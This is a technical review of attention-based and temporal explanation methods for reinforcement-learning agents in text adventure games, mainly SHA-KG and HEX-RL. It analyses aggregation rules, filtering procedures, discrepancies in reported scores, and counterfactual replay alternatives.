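| *library* | 14.3 | 15.8 | 17 | 30 |
| *acorncourt* | 0.3 | 1.6 | 10 | 30 |

KG-A2C is the fairest comparison, because SHA-KG uses it as its backbone and adds the sub-graphs and the stacked attention. SHA-KG did at least as well as KG-A2C in every game. It lost only to NAIL, which follows mostly fixed rules, and DRRN, which picks from a list of commands known to work. That list is a large advantage in *acorncourt*, where the first ten points require complicated commands.

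Based on the last column, SHA-KG earned 86% of the points in *detective*, but about 10% in *zork1* and 7% in *sorcerer*. For most of these games, an explanation of SHA-KG's play describes a beginner-level agent that rarely gets past the opening.

Over nine games, HEX-RL averaged 28.2% of the maximum score when trained with the exploration reward and 27.2% when trained on game points alone. Q\*BERT averaged 30.8%. Peng and colleagues count one game where HEX-RL was significantly better than Q\*BERT, two where it was worse, and six where the two were similar. They conclude that producing explanations does not make the agent play worse.

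That conclusion depends partly on their scores for SHA-KG, which are lower than those in SHA-KG's own paper. Their table has two columns for each agent, one for the average score over 100 test episodes at the end of training and one for the highest score over the same period.

| Game | Average in Xu and colleagues | Average in Peng and colleagues | Highest score in Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
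| *detective* | 308.0 | 246.1 | 308 |
| *library* | 15.8 | 10.0 | 15.8 |
| *ztuu* | 25.2 | 5 | 25 |
| *pentari* | 51.3 | 48.2 | 51.3 |
| *zork1* | 34.5 | 33.6 | 34.5 |
| *temple* | 7.9 | 7.9 | 6.9 |

In seven of the eight games that both papers cover, the "highest score" for SHA-KG is, up to rounding, the average that Xu and colleagues published. The exception is *temple*, where the highest score is below the average, which is impossible. This may be a copying error, since the row below *temple* in Xu and colleagues' table gives a score of 6.9 for another game. The 2022 conference version of the paper by Peng and colleagues still contains the error.

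Peng and colleagues don't say why their averages for SHA-KG are lower. The most likely reason is shorter training. They report 100,000 steps for all agents, a tenth of what Xu and colleagues used. They also describe their SHA-KG as "adapted" from the original, and the changes may have lowered its scores. But the agents in their table may not all have trained for the same time. The averages for KG-A2C match the published ones in nearly every game, which suggests that Peng and colleagues copied them instead of training that agent again.

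The difference is large enough to change the order of the agents. With Xu and colleagues' averages, and Peng and colleagues' score of 1 for *deephome*, which Xu and colleagues didn't test, SHA-KG would average 33.4% over the nine games, ahead of both Q\*BERT and HEX-RL. The comparison would be unfair, because SHA-KG had ten times the training, but it makes the claim that explanation doesn't reduce performance less secure than the table suggests. The comparison with Q\*BERT isn't conclusive evidence for HEX-RL either.

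The tables above compare SHA-KG and HEX-RL with agents of their own time, so they don't show what current systems can do. Peng and colleagues wrote in their papers that most of the best agents for text games at the time used recurrent networks, because these did better on such games than transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models. Newer work such as *TextQuests* (2025) tests how well large language models play text-based video games.

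### Removing a level of attention

To find out which parts of SHA-KG help it play, Xu and colleagues trained three reduced versions on five games and compared their learning curves with the full agent's:

- **Without the text level.** The starting query comes from the text and the score, and the only attention is over the sub-graphs. The full graph plays no part in the state vector. This version did well in some games, including *reverb* and *zork1*, and failed in others. Where it reached the best score, it needed fewer steps to get there.
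- **Without the sub-graph level.** The starting query comes from the full graph and the score, and the only attention is over the text. This version learned somewhat more slowly in some games, such as *zork1*.
- **With one weight per channel.** Four weights replace the 400 at the text level, and four replace the 200 at the sub-graph level. The learning curves were similar to the full agent's, with a small gap in the full agent's favour.

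The full agent matched or outperformed all three in every game. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two levels complement each other.

The experiment can't quite show that, because the first two versions lose information as well as attention. The version without the sub-graph level also lacks the sub-graphs, and the one without the text level lacks the full graph. In the logged steps from *zork1*, the sub-graph weights were practically equal, yet the agent learned faster in that game with the sub-graph level than without it. The benefit may therefore have come from having the sub-graphs as an extra input rather than from weighting one above another. Testing a version with the same inputs but fixed, equal weights would distinguish between these explanations.

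The version with one weight per channel scores only slightly lower, and it needs no aggregation rule because each piece of text and each sub-graph already has exactly one weight. Someone who cares more about readable weights than about a few points of score might prefer it.

A learning curve measures how well an agent plays. If the agent scores lower without the sub-graph level, that level was useful during training and over whole games. But the sub-graph with the highest weight at step 10 still may not be the reason the agent chose "take egg" at that step. An agent could depend heavily on its attention layers even if individual attention weights explained its choices poorly.

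The reviewers at NeurIPS, which accepted the paper, had similar concerns. One asked, "What exactly is the reasoning happening on the KGs here?" and suggested giving examples of which nodes "light up" for a given decision (NeurIPS, 2020). The same reviewer asked whether SHA-KG used the graph mask and requested a comparison without it. Xu and colleagues confirm in the final paper that it did, but they report no run without the mask, so it is unknown how much the mask contributes to SHA-KG's scores. The meta-reviewer accepted that the reduced versions showed the architecture was necessary for the scores, but asked for a more thorough analysis of what the model was doing, beyond attention values, "which are questionable".

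## Turning attention weights into an explanation of one action

An *aggregation rule* reduces SHA-KG's 600 attention weights per command to one score for each piece of text and each sub-graph. Researchers apply the rule after the agent has chosen its command, so changing the rule can completely change the explanation but not the command.

### One set of weights, five rules

Xu and colleagues add up the 25 largest weights in each channel and apply a softmax to the four totals:

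$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\exp(S_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} \exp(S_j)}$$

Here Sᵢ is the total for channel i. They read the channel with the highest score as the one the agent focuses on. They argue that a whole piece of text or a sub-graph is more like a region of a picture than like a single word, and that attention over regions has helped people interpret agents. The comparison is reasonable only up to a point, because the picture network that inspired this part of SHA-KG has one weight per channel and needs no rule for combining them, while SHA-KG has 50 or 100.

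They also tried other rules and kept this one because they found that it "can best interpret the processes", but they don't explain what made one interpretation better than another. If they chose the rule whose results made the most sense to them, it will tend to give plausible explanations whether or not the weights determined the action.

The supplement to their paper makes it possible to compare the rules. It logs the first 15 steps of *zork1* and *ztuu* and gives the scores under several rules at each step. At the start of *ztuu*, the player stands at the entrance to a tunnel with a cheap sword and a brass lantern, and the agent types "turn brass off". The four sub-graphs score as follows:

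| Rule | Links between rooms | Objects in the room | Carried objects | Facts unconnected to "you" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest weight | 0.245 | 0.255 | 0.249 | 0.251 |
| Average of all 50 | 0.251 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 0.253 |
| Sum of the 10 largest | 0.223 | 0.243 | 0.252 | 0.282 |
| Sum of the 25 largest (the paper's rule) | 0.215 | 0.165 | 0.279 | 0.341 |
| Sum of all 50 | 0.251 | 0.042 | 0.328 | 0.379 |

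The carried objects at best tie for first, though a reader would probably expect them to lead because the lantern is one of them. The objects in the room come first under one rule and last under three others. All of these scores are correct, and the room's rank varies because its sub-graph has the largest single weight but low weights overall.

### Why the sum and the average differ so much

The average rule and the sum rule use the same information, because the sum of 50 weights is just 50 times their average. The softmax makes the difference. If Aᵢ and Aⱼ are the average weights of two sub-graphs, the ratio of their scores is

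$$\exp(A_i - A_j) \ \text{under the average rule,} \qquad \exp\big(50\,(A_i - A_j)\big) \ \text{under the sum rule.}$$

In the table, the average rule gives the links between rooms a score of 0.251 and the objects in the room a score of 0.242, a ratio of 1.04. The difference between the two average weights is ln(0.251/0.242), or about 0.037. Multiplying that difference by 50 gives about 1.8, which raises the ratio to exp(1.8), or about 6. The log gives a similar ratio, since 0.251/0.042 is also about 6.

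The number 50 is only the length of the vectors. If Xu and colleagues had used vectors of 100 numbers with the same average weights, the ratio would be about 36. The explanation would then make the agent's preference for one sub-graph over another look overwhelming, even though the preference would be no stronger.

Neither rule gives each sub-graph's share of the attention. If the four weights at each position add up to 1, as they appear to in the logs, the average weights behind the table are about 0.256, 0.220, 0.261 and 0.264. The objects in the room therefore have 22% of the weight, but the sum rule gives them 4%. The average rule instead shrinks the differences between sub-graphs. A sub-graph with all the weight at every position would score only e/(e + 3), or 0.475, and the other three would score 0.175 each despite having no weight. The plain averages already add up to 1, so an explanation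 could report them without the second softmax.

The exaggeration is greater for the text, where each channel has 100 weights. At step 7 of the *zork1* log, the agent is up the tree and types "take egg", for which it earns 5 points:

| Rule | Room description | Things the player carries | The game's reply | Last command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest weight | 0.258 | 0.253 | 0.259 | 0.231 |
| Average of all 100 | 0.263 | 0.202 | 0.331 | 0.204 |
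| Sum of the 10 largest | 0.422 | 0.002 | 0.574 | 0.003 |
| Sum of the 25 largest (the paper's rule) | 0.061 | 0.000 | 0.939 | 0.000 |
| Sum of all 100 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

At this step, the room description and the game's reply are word for word the same, because the game prints the description when the player arrives. Both mention the nest and the jewelled egg. SHA-KG encodes them with separate recurrent networks, which turn the same words into different vectors. The average weights behind the table are about 0.55 for the reply and 0.32 for the description. Under the paper's rule, the agent seems to rely on the reply and ignore the description, but the difference in weight can't mean that the agent used the content of one passage and not the other.

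The two texts are also identical one step earlier, when the agent types "up" to climb the tree. At that step, the paper's rule favours the reply by 0.706 to 0.294, while the sum of all 100 weights favours the description by 0.932 to 0.068. Someone who trusted either rule would report a strong preference between identical texts, and which text they reported would depend on the rule.

### How often the rules disagree

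These examples may be unusual. Across all 15 steps of the *ztuu* log, the paper's rule and the sum of all 50 weights rank the same sub-graph first in nine steps and different ones in five. In the remaining step, all four sub-graphs tie at 0.250 under the sum rule.

Three of the five disagreements occur at "east", "north" and "northwest", the only plain movement commands in the log. For all three, the sum rule ranks the links between rooms first, which is the obvious explanation for moving, while the paper's rule ranks one of the two object sub-graphs first. At "north", for example, the links between rooms score highest under the sum rule (0.284), and the objects in the room score highest under the paper's rule (0.268).

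This weakens the claim that the 25 largest weights give the best interpretation, even if interpretations are judged by how sensible they look. It doesn't show that the sum rule is better, though. Its lead at "east" is only 0.252 to 0.251, and both rules put the links between rooms first for "turn lantern off", where that makes little sense.

Some explanations don't depend on the rule. At step 2, the lantern is off and the agent types "throw brass", which jolts the lantern back on and earns 5 points. The sub-graph of carried objects ranks first under every sum rule and at least ties for first under the others. This explanation is sensible, but the lead is tiny. The carried objects have an average weight of about 0.255, and the other sub-graphs have between 0.243 and 0.251.

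Three steps later, the lantern is off again and the agent repeats the command. The paper's rule ranks the objects in the room above the carried objects, 0.275 to 0.272, while the sum rule ranks the carried objects higher, 0.276 to 0.269. The disagreement may not matter much here, because the extraction program has recorded the lantern in both sub-graphs.

### Equal scores in *zork1*

The sub-graph scores stay nearly equal in the last ten steps of *zork1*, as in the first five. When the agent takes the egg, all four score between 0.248 and 0.251 under every rule. Going west through the open window earns 10 points, the most of any move in this log, and every sub-graph scores exactly 0.250 there under every rule. The scores differ most just after the agent takes the egg, when it types "put egg in egg". At that step, the carried objects, which now include the egg, score lowest under the paper's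 rule (0.237), and the facts unconnected to "you" score highest (0.262).

Equal scores can arise in two ways. The simplest is that the weights are flat, with each sub-graph getting about 0.25 at every position. But uneven weights can also cancel out. A case with two sub-graphs and two positions shows how:

| | Room, position 1 | Room, position 2 | Carried, position 1 | Carried, position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
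| Flat weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weights that cancel | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

In both rows, the two sub-graphs have the same largest weight, average and sum, so every rule gives each of them a score of 0.5. But with flat weights the network averages the two sub-graphs, while with the other weights it takes the first number mainly from the room and the second mainly from the carried objects. Attention therefore treats the sub-graphs alike only when the weights are flat.

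The logs contain only the scores, so they don't show which of the two happened in *zork1*, but flat weights seem more likely. Each sub-graph's 50 weights add up to 12.5 on average, and no two of these totals differ by more than about 0.05 at any of the 15 steps. The largest weights are also nearly equal across sub-graphs, as are the sums of the top 10 and top 25. Uneven weights could produce this only if their differences cancelled almost perfectly in all of these measures at every step. The full table of 200 weights for a single step would show whether they are flat.

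### The example of "lower implement"

Xu and colleagues illustrate their explanations with one decision from *ztuu*, in which the agent types "lower implement" and earns a reward. "Implement" seems to be the game's short name for "Multi-Implementeers", a candy bar sold at a souvenir stand, and "lower" means to put it down. In their account, the agent attends most to the room description, then to the game's reply and the last command, all of which contain "implement". The sub-graph of objects in the room has the highest score. They conclude that the reasoning process enables the agent to choose rewarded actions.

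The reward shows that the command was a good one, but not that the parts with the most attention led to it. If the last command also contained "implement", the agent may have been repeating something that had just earned a point, and the account doesn't rule this out.

The 15 logged steps of *ztuu* don't include "lower implement". The nearest match is "lower multi", which uses the other half of the candy bar's name and which the agent types at steps 12 and 13. At step 12, all four sub-graphs score between 0.245 and 0.255 under every rule. Step 13 is closer to the published example, because the description and the reply both mention the Multi-Implementeers and the last command was also "lower multi". Its scores are:

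| Rule | Links between rooms | Objects in the room | Carried objects | Facts unconnected to "you" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest weight | 0.248 | 0.252 | 0.249 | 0.252 |
| Average of all 50 | 0.250 | 0.249 | 0.250 | 0.251 |
| Sum of the 10 largest | 0.234 | 0.257 | 0.240 | 0.269 |
| Sum of the 25 largest (the paper's rule) | 0.225 | 0.253 | 0.234 | 0.288 |
| Sum of all 50 | 0.242 | 0.219 | 0.245 | 0.294 |

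At the text level, this step fits the published account, since the room description scores 0.998 under the paper's rule. The sub-graph rankings don't fit it, because the objects in the room rank second under the paper's rule and last under the sum of all weights. The sub-graph of facts unconnected to "you" ranks first instead, as it also does at steps 14 and 15 under the paper's rule, but the published illustration omits it for lack of space. The average weights used for the table all lie between 0.247 and 0.254, so this lead is small.

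The published example may come from a later step or another playthrough, so it is consistent with the log. But the same explanation would not hold in the closest available case.

At step 14, all four pieces of text are identical to those at step 13, and the paper's rule ranks the four sub-graphs in the same order. Yet the agent types "lower gores", which puts down a different candy bar. The score has gone up by one point and the stored graph may have changed slightly, but the most likely reason is chance, since the policy only gives each command a probability. A map of attention might explain why the agent was likely to put down a candy bar, but it can't explain why it put down one bar and then the other.

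### HEX-RL's sentences

Peng and colleagues designed HEX-RL to point to specific triples, which they say SHA-KG can't do. For each sub-graph, the procedure is:

1. Add up the attention weights of each node.
2. Keep the k nodes with the highest totals, along with their edges.
3. Turn the resulting triples into sentences with a template for each kind of fact.

"Player, has, object" becomes "I have object", for example, and "forest, north, house" becomes "Forest is in the north of house". Peng and colleagues compare the results with sentences that they select from the game text by text attention. They give examples where they think the graph did better and examples where it failed:

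| Game and command | From text attention | From graph attention | Their verdict on the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| *zork1*, "open bottle" | "On the table is an elongated brown sack, smelling of hot peppers." | "I am in the Kitchen now. I have bottle. Bottle is interactable." | Better |
| *library*, "use key" | "The shelves are nearly bare." | "I have key. key is interactable." | Better |
| *zork1*, "go north" | "You are facing the north side of a white house." | "Trees is north of north of house." | Better |
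| *zork1*, "go up" | "This is a path winding through a dimly lit forest." | "tree is interactable." | Failed |
| *library*, "go west" | "The door out is to the north." | "I am in the Rare Books now." | Failed |

The graph sentences are clumsy but short, and for commands about objects they name the right object. All the published failures involve movement commands, for which the graph often has no suitable fact.

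Their verdicts are about how well the sentences read as reasons. "Egg is interactable" counts as a success and "tree is interactable" as a failure, although they have the same form and the action "go up" means climbing that tree. If HEX-RL selected both facts the same way, neither is obviously the more accurate report of its computation.

In *library*, the agent goes west although the text mentions only a door to the north. The move probably wastes a turn, and there may be no good reason for it. A faithful explanation of such a move should look weak, but the procedure can't show this because it always returns the k highest nodes, even when their lead is small or the command is strange. For SHA-KG's "put egg in egg", it might well return "I have egg", which is true and sounds like a reason.

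### From nodes to triples

HEX-RL's explanations contain whole triples, but the procedure selects them by ranking nodes and then taking the edges attached to them. If "bottle" has a high total weight, then "I have bottle" and "bottle is interactable" can both enter the explanation, and the weights can't be used to tell which fact mattered. This makes the procedure closer to SHA-KG's highlighted nodes than the criticism suggests.

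Peng and colleagues don't give the value of k used in the selection, and the published explanations vary from one sentence to three. They also restrict the selection to "valid" entities without defining the word. If any entity in the current sub-graph is valid, it is informative that the explanation of "use key" mentions the key. But if valid entities have to appear in the command, the match is guaranteed and is no evidence about attention.

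The source of the node weights is a larger uncertainty, because the formulas give weights only to positions in a vector. Taken literally, the first step of the procedure would fail. It adds up each row of the weight table over m columns, where m is the number of sub-graphs in the formulas. If the softmax makes the four weights in each row add up to 1, as it appears to in SHA-KG's logs for almost the same formula, then all the nodes would tie with a total of 1 and the procedure could not pick the top k.

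HEX-RL must therefore include a step that the formulas leave out. It might use the lower-level GAT weights, multiply those by the weight of the sub-graph, or apply the upper attention to the nodes before the GAT output becomes a single vector. Each choice could produce a different sentence from the same network, so anyone who reuses the method should check in the code which weights it adds up.

The GAT weights would need their own aggregation rule, because each weight belongs to a pair of nodes. Suppose three objects each give "interactable" a weight of 0.4, and one object gives "nest" a weight of 0.6. Adding the weights puts "interactable" first by 1.2 to 0.6, while averaging them puts "nest" first by 0.6 to 0.4. Addition favours nodes with many neighbours, such as an attribute that nearly every object has. This could be one reason "interactable" appears so often in HEX-RL's explanations,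 although a simpler one is that its graphs contain few other attributes. SHA-KG's highlighted nodes also need such a rule, but Xu and colleagues don't state theirs. They say they use the GATs mainly to encode the graph rather than to assign attention.

### What to report with an attention map

A reader can't judge an attention map without knowing the aggregation rule, including how many weights it keeps, whether it adds or averages them, and whether it applies a second softmax. For a method like HEX-RL's, the reader also needs to know the value of k, how the method tests whether entities are valid, and where the node weights come from. Researchers should fix the rule before they look at the explanations, or choose it on some games and report the results on others, so that they can't pick whichever rule gives the most convincing explanations.

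The raw weights should also be available. SHA-KG's 600 numbers per command would fit easily in a supplementary file, and they would show whether the equal scores in *zork1* come from flat weights. In the main text, the average weight of each channel is enough to show how far one channel leads another. For HEX-RL, the selected nodes' totals could appear next to the highest total among the nodes left out.

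Finally, the explanation should include the results under other rules. For "throw brass" at step 2, it might read, "Carried objects, average weight 0.255 against 0.251 for the next sub-graph; first under every sum rule." For "north" at step 8, the two rules give different sub-graphs, so it would be better to report that the weights don't single out any sub-graph than to give the answer from one rule.

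## Explaining a whole game

In *zork1*, the agent should pick up a lamp early on, although this earns no points. The lamp becomes useful only much later, when the player has to get through a dark place. Peng and colleagues use this example to explain why attention weights at one step aren't enough. When the agent takes the lamp, "lamp is interactable" may well have the largest weight, but the same triple would be in the graph if the lamp were broken. The lamp is worth taking because of the dark place ahead, and the graph can't include a place that the agent hasn't yet reached in the current game.

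Anything the agent has learned about the dark place from earlier games is stored in its network's parameters. Training gives earlier actions credit for later rewards, but very little when many moves separate them. With HEX-RL's discounting, a reward of 10 points that is 30 moves away counts as about 0.4 points. At this step, an agent that has learned to prepare for the dark could produce the same attention map as one that picks up everything it finds.

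HEX-RL therefore also gives a *temporally extended* explanation, which names a later step that the action makes possible. In the paper's opening example, the agent climbs a tree, and the attention-based explanation is that the agent is on the forest path and that trees are interactable. The temporal explanation is "Agent needs this action to: take egg at Up a tree". This is a much better reason for climbing a tree, but it is also a stronger claim, because "needs" implies that the agent couldn't have taken the egg otherwise.

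### From 300 saved games to an explanation

After training, Peng and colleagues let the agent play 300 games and save every step, including the text, the graph, the command, the score and the critic's value estimate. To explain an earlier step A, the program looks for later steps B that seem to depend on it, and applies three filters:

1. It keeps B if P(A | B), the share of games with B that also contain A, is above 0.5.
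2. It gives the text at A, the command at A and the text at B to CALM (Contextual Action Language Model), a version of GPT-2 that learned from transcripts of people playing text games. It keeps B if the command at B is among CALM's top 20 suggestions.
3. It keeps B if the two commands mention the same thing, the two graphs have an entity in common, or the two steps happen in the same place. A step B that earns a reward or has a high value estimate, positive or negative, also stays.

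The program works backwards from a goal, such as taking the egg, to find the most likely chain of steps that leads to it. The steps that remain become the explanation, either as a sentence like the one about the egg or as a shortened log of the game.

Peng and colleagues call the first filter Bayesian and write it as

$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(B \mid A)\,C(A)}{C(B)}$$

where C counts occurrences in the saved games. If each step counts at most once per game, P(B | A) is the number of games with both steps divided by the number with A. C(A) then cancels, which leaves

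$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{C(A \cap B)}{C(B)}$$

So the filter only requires counting. Suppose "open egg" occurs in 120 of the 300 games, and the agent reaches the forest path, where the tree is, by three routes equally often. The counts below are invented.

| Earlier step A | Games with both A and "open egg" | P(A given "open egg") | Did "open egg" depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "take egg" | 120 | 1 | Yes |
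| "look" | 120 | 1 | No |
| First route to the path | 40 | 0.33 | On one of the three |
| Second route to the path | 40 | 0.33 | On one of the three |
| Third route to the path | 40 | 0.33 | On one of the three |

"Take egg" passes with a perfect score, as it should. But so does "look", because the agent types it at some point in all 300 games. The program would therefore treat looking as a required step before opening the egg.

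Comparing this share with the share of all games that contain A would remove this error. If the agent takes the egg in 150 of the 300 games, the share rises from 0.5 overall to 1 among the games with "open egg". For "look", the share is 1 in both cases, so looking has no connection with opening the egg. Peng and colleagues don't describe such a correction, and it wouldn't solve the problem completely. If the agent also picks up some leaves whenever it visits the forest, the share for "take leaves" would rise too, although opening the egg doesn't require leaves.

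The routes have the opposite problem. The agent has to take one of the three to reach the path, but none appears in more than half of the games, so the filter drops them all. If the agent used one route in 72 of the 120 games, that route would score 0.6 and enter the explanation, even though the map would be the same and the other two routes would work just as well. What the filter keeps therefore depends on the agent's habits as well as the rules of the game.

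A score below 1 is more informative than a high one, because if the agent opened the egg in even one game without doing A first, A wasn't strictly necessary. A threshold of 0.5 still accepts steps that the agent skipped in almost half of the games.

### What the later filters add

CALM should remove some accidental pairs, but it tests whether B is a natural command in its scene rather than whether B depends on A. If A is "look" and B is "open egg", CALM is given the scene at B, which includes a jewelled egg with a clasp, and suggests commands that a person might type there. "Open egg" is likely to be among its 20 suggestions whatever the agent did at A, so the filter would keep the pair even though looking did nothing to make opening the egg possible.

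Peng and colleagues chose CALM partly because they expected human-like steps to make explanations more natural. That may be true, but the agent can type a command that people often use for a different reason than they would, or by chance. If the agent solves a puzzle in a way no person would, this filter is likely to discard the step that solved it.

The third filter may remove very little. A pair of steps, A and B, passes if it meets any one of the filter's conditions, and one condition is that the graphs at A and B share an entity. HEX-RL's full graph keeps everything since the start of the game, so if the filter uses that graph, nearly every pair would pass. The paper's example, a lamp that appears in both observations, suggests a narrower test on the current scene. The paper also gives no figure for a "high" value estimate.

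That value estimate is the only number any of the filters use from the agent's network. The filters don't use the attention weights to choose the steps, so a good temporal explanation is not evidence that those weights are faithful.

### Four published explanations

Peng and colleagues print three temporal explanations as successes and one as a failure:

| Game and goal | Commands in the log | Commands in the explanation |
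|---|---|---|
| *zork1*, take the egg | 5 | "up", "take egg" |
| *library*, take the book | 6 | "undo door", "south", "take all" |
| *balances*, examine the pile | 11 | "examine book", "examine furniture", "examine pile" |
| *zork1*, open the window (failure) | 8 | "open window" |

The first is short and sensible, although it leaves out how the agent got to the tree. The second omits "undo door with key", the command that unlocked the rare books room. Like taking the lamp, unlocking the door earns no points by itself but makes a later reward possible, so temporal explanations should include steps like it. It isn't clear which filter removed it.

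The explanation from *balances* includes unnecessary steps and omits necessary ones. The pile is some oats that a horse is eating in a valley, and the log contains no evidence that the agent had to read a spell book or search broken furniture before examining it. The agent did have to make two moves to get from the hut to the valley, and the explanation omits both. The furniture search probably stayed in because finding a box there earns five points.

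That find doesn't appear in the game's log, where the reply to "examine furniture" is that the player sees nothing special. In the explanation, the reply is that the player finds the box and scores. This text may come from another of the saved games, which would mean that the program treats two steps as the same when the place and the command match, even if the results differ. It could also be an editing error. Either way, readers would learn about an event that, according to the log, didn't happen in this game.

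In the failed example, the agent wanders around the forest and the house before it opens the window, and the explanation contains only the last command. Peng and colleagues say that the player must first reach the north side of the house, and that so many combinations of moves lead there that the first filter can't find the essential ones. The three-routes example has the same problem with fewer routes. The log also contains a route to the window that avoids the north side. The agent's third command takes it from a clearing to behind the house, but it leaves and comes back before opening the window.

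They conclude that explanations get worse as a game offers more ways to reach the same state. The arithmetic supports this, since each of n equally common routes scores 1/n. With only two routes, each scores 0.5, which is not above the threshold. But they infer the conclusion from reading examples and don't measure explanation quality against the number of routes. Such a decline is a serious limit for text games, where a player can usually walk to the same place in several ways.

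### A causal model drawn in advance

Peng and colleagues describe their method as learning a "graphical causal model" and say it was inspired by *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019). In that paper, a person first draws a graph of which variables affect which others and through which actions, so causes aren't inferred from counts. The program then uses the agent's experience to learn equations for the size of each effect.

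The main example is a simplified version of the strategy game *StarCraft II* with four actions and nine variables. A user asks why the agent built a supply depot and not barracks. The program follows the arrows from each action to the reward and reports where the two chains differ. The agent has one supply depot, while the model gives three as the best number when the agent would build barracks. The program answers that the agent built a supply depot to have more of them, because the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

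A graph like this could explain well why the agent takes the lamp. One arrow would lead from taking the lamp to having light, and others from light to the rooms beyond and the points there. But someone has to know about the dark place and draw the arrows beforehand, a weakness Madumal and colleagues acknowledge. Doing so is feasible with nine variables but much harder in a game with hundreds of objects and places.

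The model also describes the environment rather than the agent's network, so it can be right about the game but wrong about why the agent acted. Madumal and colleagues partly check this by using the equations to predict the agent's next action. With the best of three methods of fitting the equations, the predictions were right 94.7% of the time in *StarCraft II* but only 56.9% in a walking task with continuous actions. In a study with 120 people, those who saw the causal explanations predicted the agent's actions better than those who saw none (10.9 points out of 16, against 8.5), but did not trust the agent significantly more.

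### Replaying the game without a step

Playing the same game without taking the lamp is a more direct way to find out whether the agent needed it. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TrajEvolve*, use this kind of test to train language-model agents. They delete one step from a successful run and replay the remaining commands, leaving out any that have become impossible. If the task still succeeds, the step was redundant; otherwise, they label it necessary.

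In one run, the agent has to put a clean knife on a side table. It opens two drawers without finding a knife, then takes one from the countertop, washes it and delivers it. When the run is replayed, it still succeeds without the four drawer steps but fails if any one of the other six is removed. The replay also shows how later steps depend on earlier ones, since without the walk to the countertop the agent can't take, wash or deliver the knife.

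This test would correct both errors in the egg example. The egg would still open without "look", and "take egg" would fail without the route that the agent used in that game, even if other routes exist. HEX-RL's games already let the program save and restore a position, so the test seems practical as long as random events can repeat exactly.

Wen and colleagues name two limits of replay. The first concerns steps that only gather information, such as "examine". Replay repeats fixed commands, so deleting one of these steps never changes the later commands, even if the agent chose its next command because of what it read. Wen and colleagues keep all such steps by default. The drawers pose a similar problem for explanation. Opening them was redundant in hindsight, but an agent that doesn't know where the knife is has a good reason to do so.

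The second limit is that an action can be unnecessary even if deleting it makes the task fail. Suppose an agent opens a cabinet, goes to the bathroom, returns to the cabinet and takes some clothes. Deleting only the return makes the task fail, although the whole trip was unnecessary. The agent makes a similar loop in the failed example from *zork1*, where it reaches the back of the house, leaves and returns before opening the window.

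*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) rejects deleting a step because deletion puts the agent in situations unlike those it normally meets. It recommends replacing the action at that step with a new one drawn from the agent's own policy. A step with almost no direct effect on the outcome can then still matter a great deal by changing what the agent does later.

To measure that, the agent has to continue playing instead of repeating old commands. Canale and Soulis (2026) do this in *ReplayRCA* to diagnose failed runs. In each of five trials, they restore the state before a step, replace one action and let the same agent finish. They then run five trials with the original action and subtract that success rate, since an agent that acts partly by chance may do better on a second try anyway. Suppose the agent gets through the dark place in four of five games after taking the lamp and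 in one of five after doing something else. Taking the lamp would then raise the success rate by 60 percentage points, though five games on each side is a small sample.

Saulières's survey of explainable reinforcement learning includes six works that build explanations from a similar comparison. In one, Saulières writes, the user proposes a different action, the agent's policy continues from there, and the explanation compares the rewards of the two sequences. A user could find out this way what would have happened if HEX-RL had left the lamp behind, and the answer would be about this agent rather than about how people play.

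Searching backwards from a goal is another option, and it would make better use of the knowledge graph. *Success Leaves Detours* (2026) starts from the facts that complete the goal, finds the actions that produced them, and then finds the facts those actions required. "Open egg" requires having the egg, "take egg" produced that fact, and "up" put the player within reach of the egg. The search skips "look" because it changes nothing. HEX-RL saves its graph at every step and could supply many of these facts, but an extraction error would break the chain. For example, its graph wrongly lists the bottle as carried, so a search for the action that picked it up could find nothing or credit the wrong step.

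## Using graph attention with vehicles, traffic signals and teams of agents

SHA-KG and HEX-RL have to extract entities from text, and many of their bad explanations come from that step. A simulator of cars or robots can directly give the agent the position and speed of every nearby object, which removes most extraction errors. It's also easier to compare the attention weights with the scene, because anyone can see whether the car with the largest weight is the one about to hit the agent. However, a large weight still may not explain the agent's action.

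The edges also differ from those in a text game, which have names such as "in" or "is". An edge between physical objects often means only that they are close together or present at the same time, so the network has to learn how they are related.

### Attention over everything in the scene

In *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues (2018) trained an agent on Box-World, a puzzle in a room of 12 × 12 pixels. A coloured pixel by itself is a key. Two adjacent pixels are a locked box, where the right pixel is the lock and the left pixel is the content, usually another key. The agent has to open the correct boxes in the correct order to reach a gem. Each key works only once, and opening a wrong box ends the level.

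Nobody gives this agent a list of objects. A small image network turns the picture into a grid of feature lists, and every location in the grid becomes a node, whether or not it contains anything. Every node has an edge to every other node. From its features, each node i computes a query qᵢ, a label kᵢ (usually called a "key", which would be confusing here) and a value vᵢ. The attention is then

$$w_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad a_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, v_j$$

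where d is the length of the query and label lists. The score multiplies something from node i by something from node j, so different nodes can rank the others differently. The fixed ranking that Brody and colleagues proved for the original GAT therefore doesn't apply.

The agent solved more than 98% of the levels, while versions with ordinary image layers instead of attention solved fewer than 75%. In the published map for one level, one attention head gives most of each key's weight to the locks that the key can open, and another gives most of it to the agent's position.

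The map from keys to locks appears to record the agent's options, but a key and its lock have the same colour, so the head might only be matching colours. To test this, Zambaldi and colleagues repeated the analysis with inputs that paired keys and locks arbitrarily. Attention from keys still went to the locks they could open, and attention from locks still went to their keys. This is the most careful check of a map's meaning among the systems in this section, because it rules out a specific alternative explanation.

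The attention map doesn't show that the weights decide which box the agent opens. After the attention layers, the network keeps only the largest value of each feature across the room and computes the move from those values. Information that the layers pass from a lock to its key can affect the move only if it is kept in this step, which the map doesn't show.

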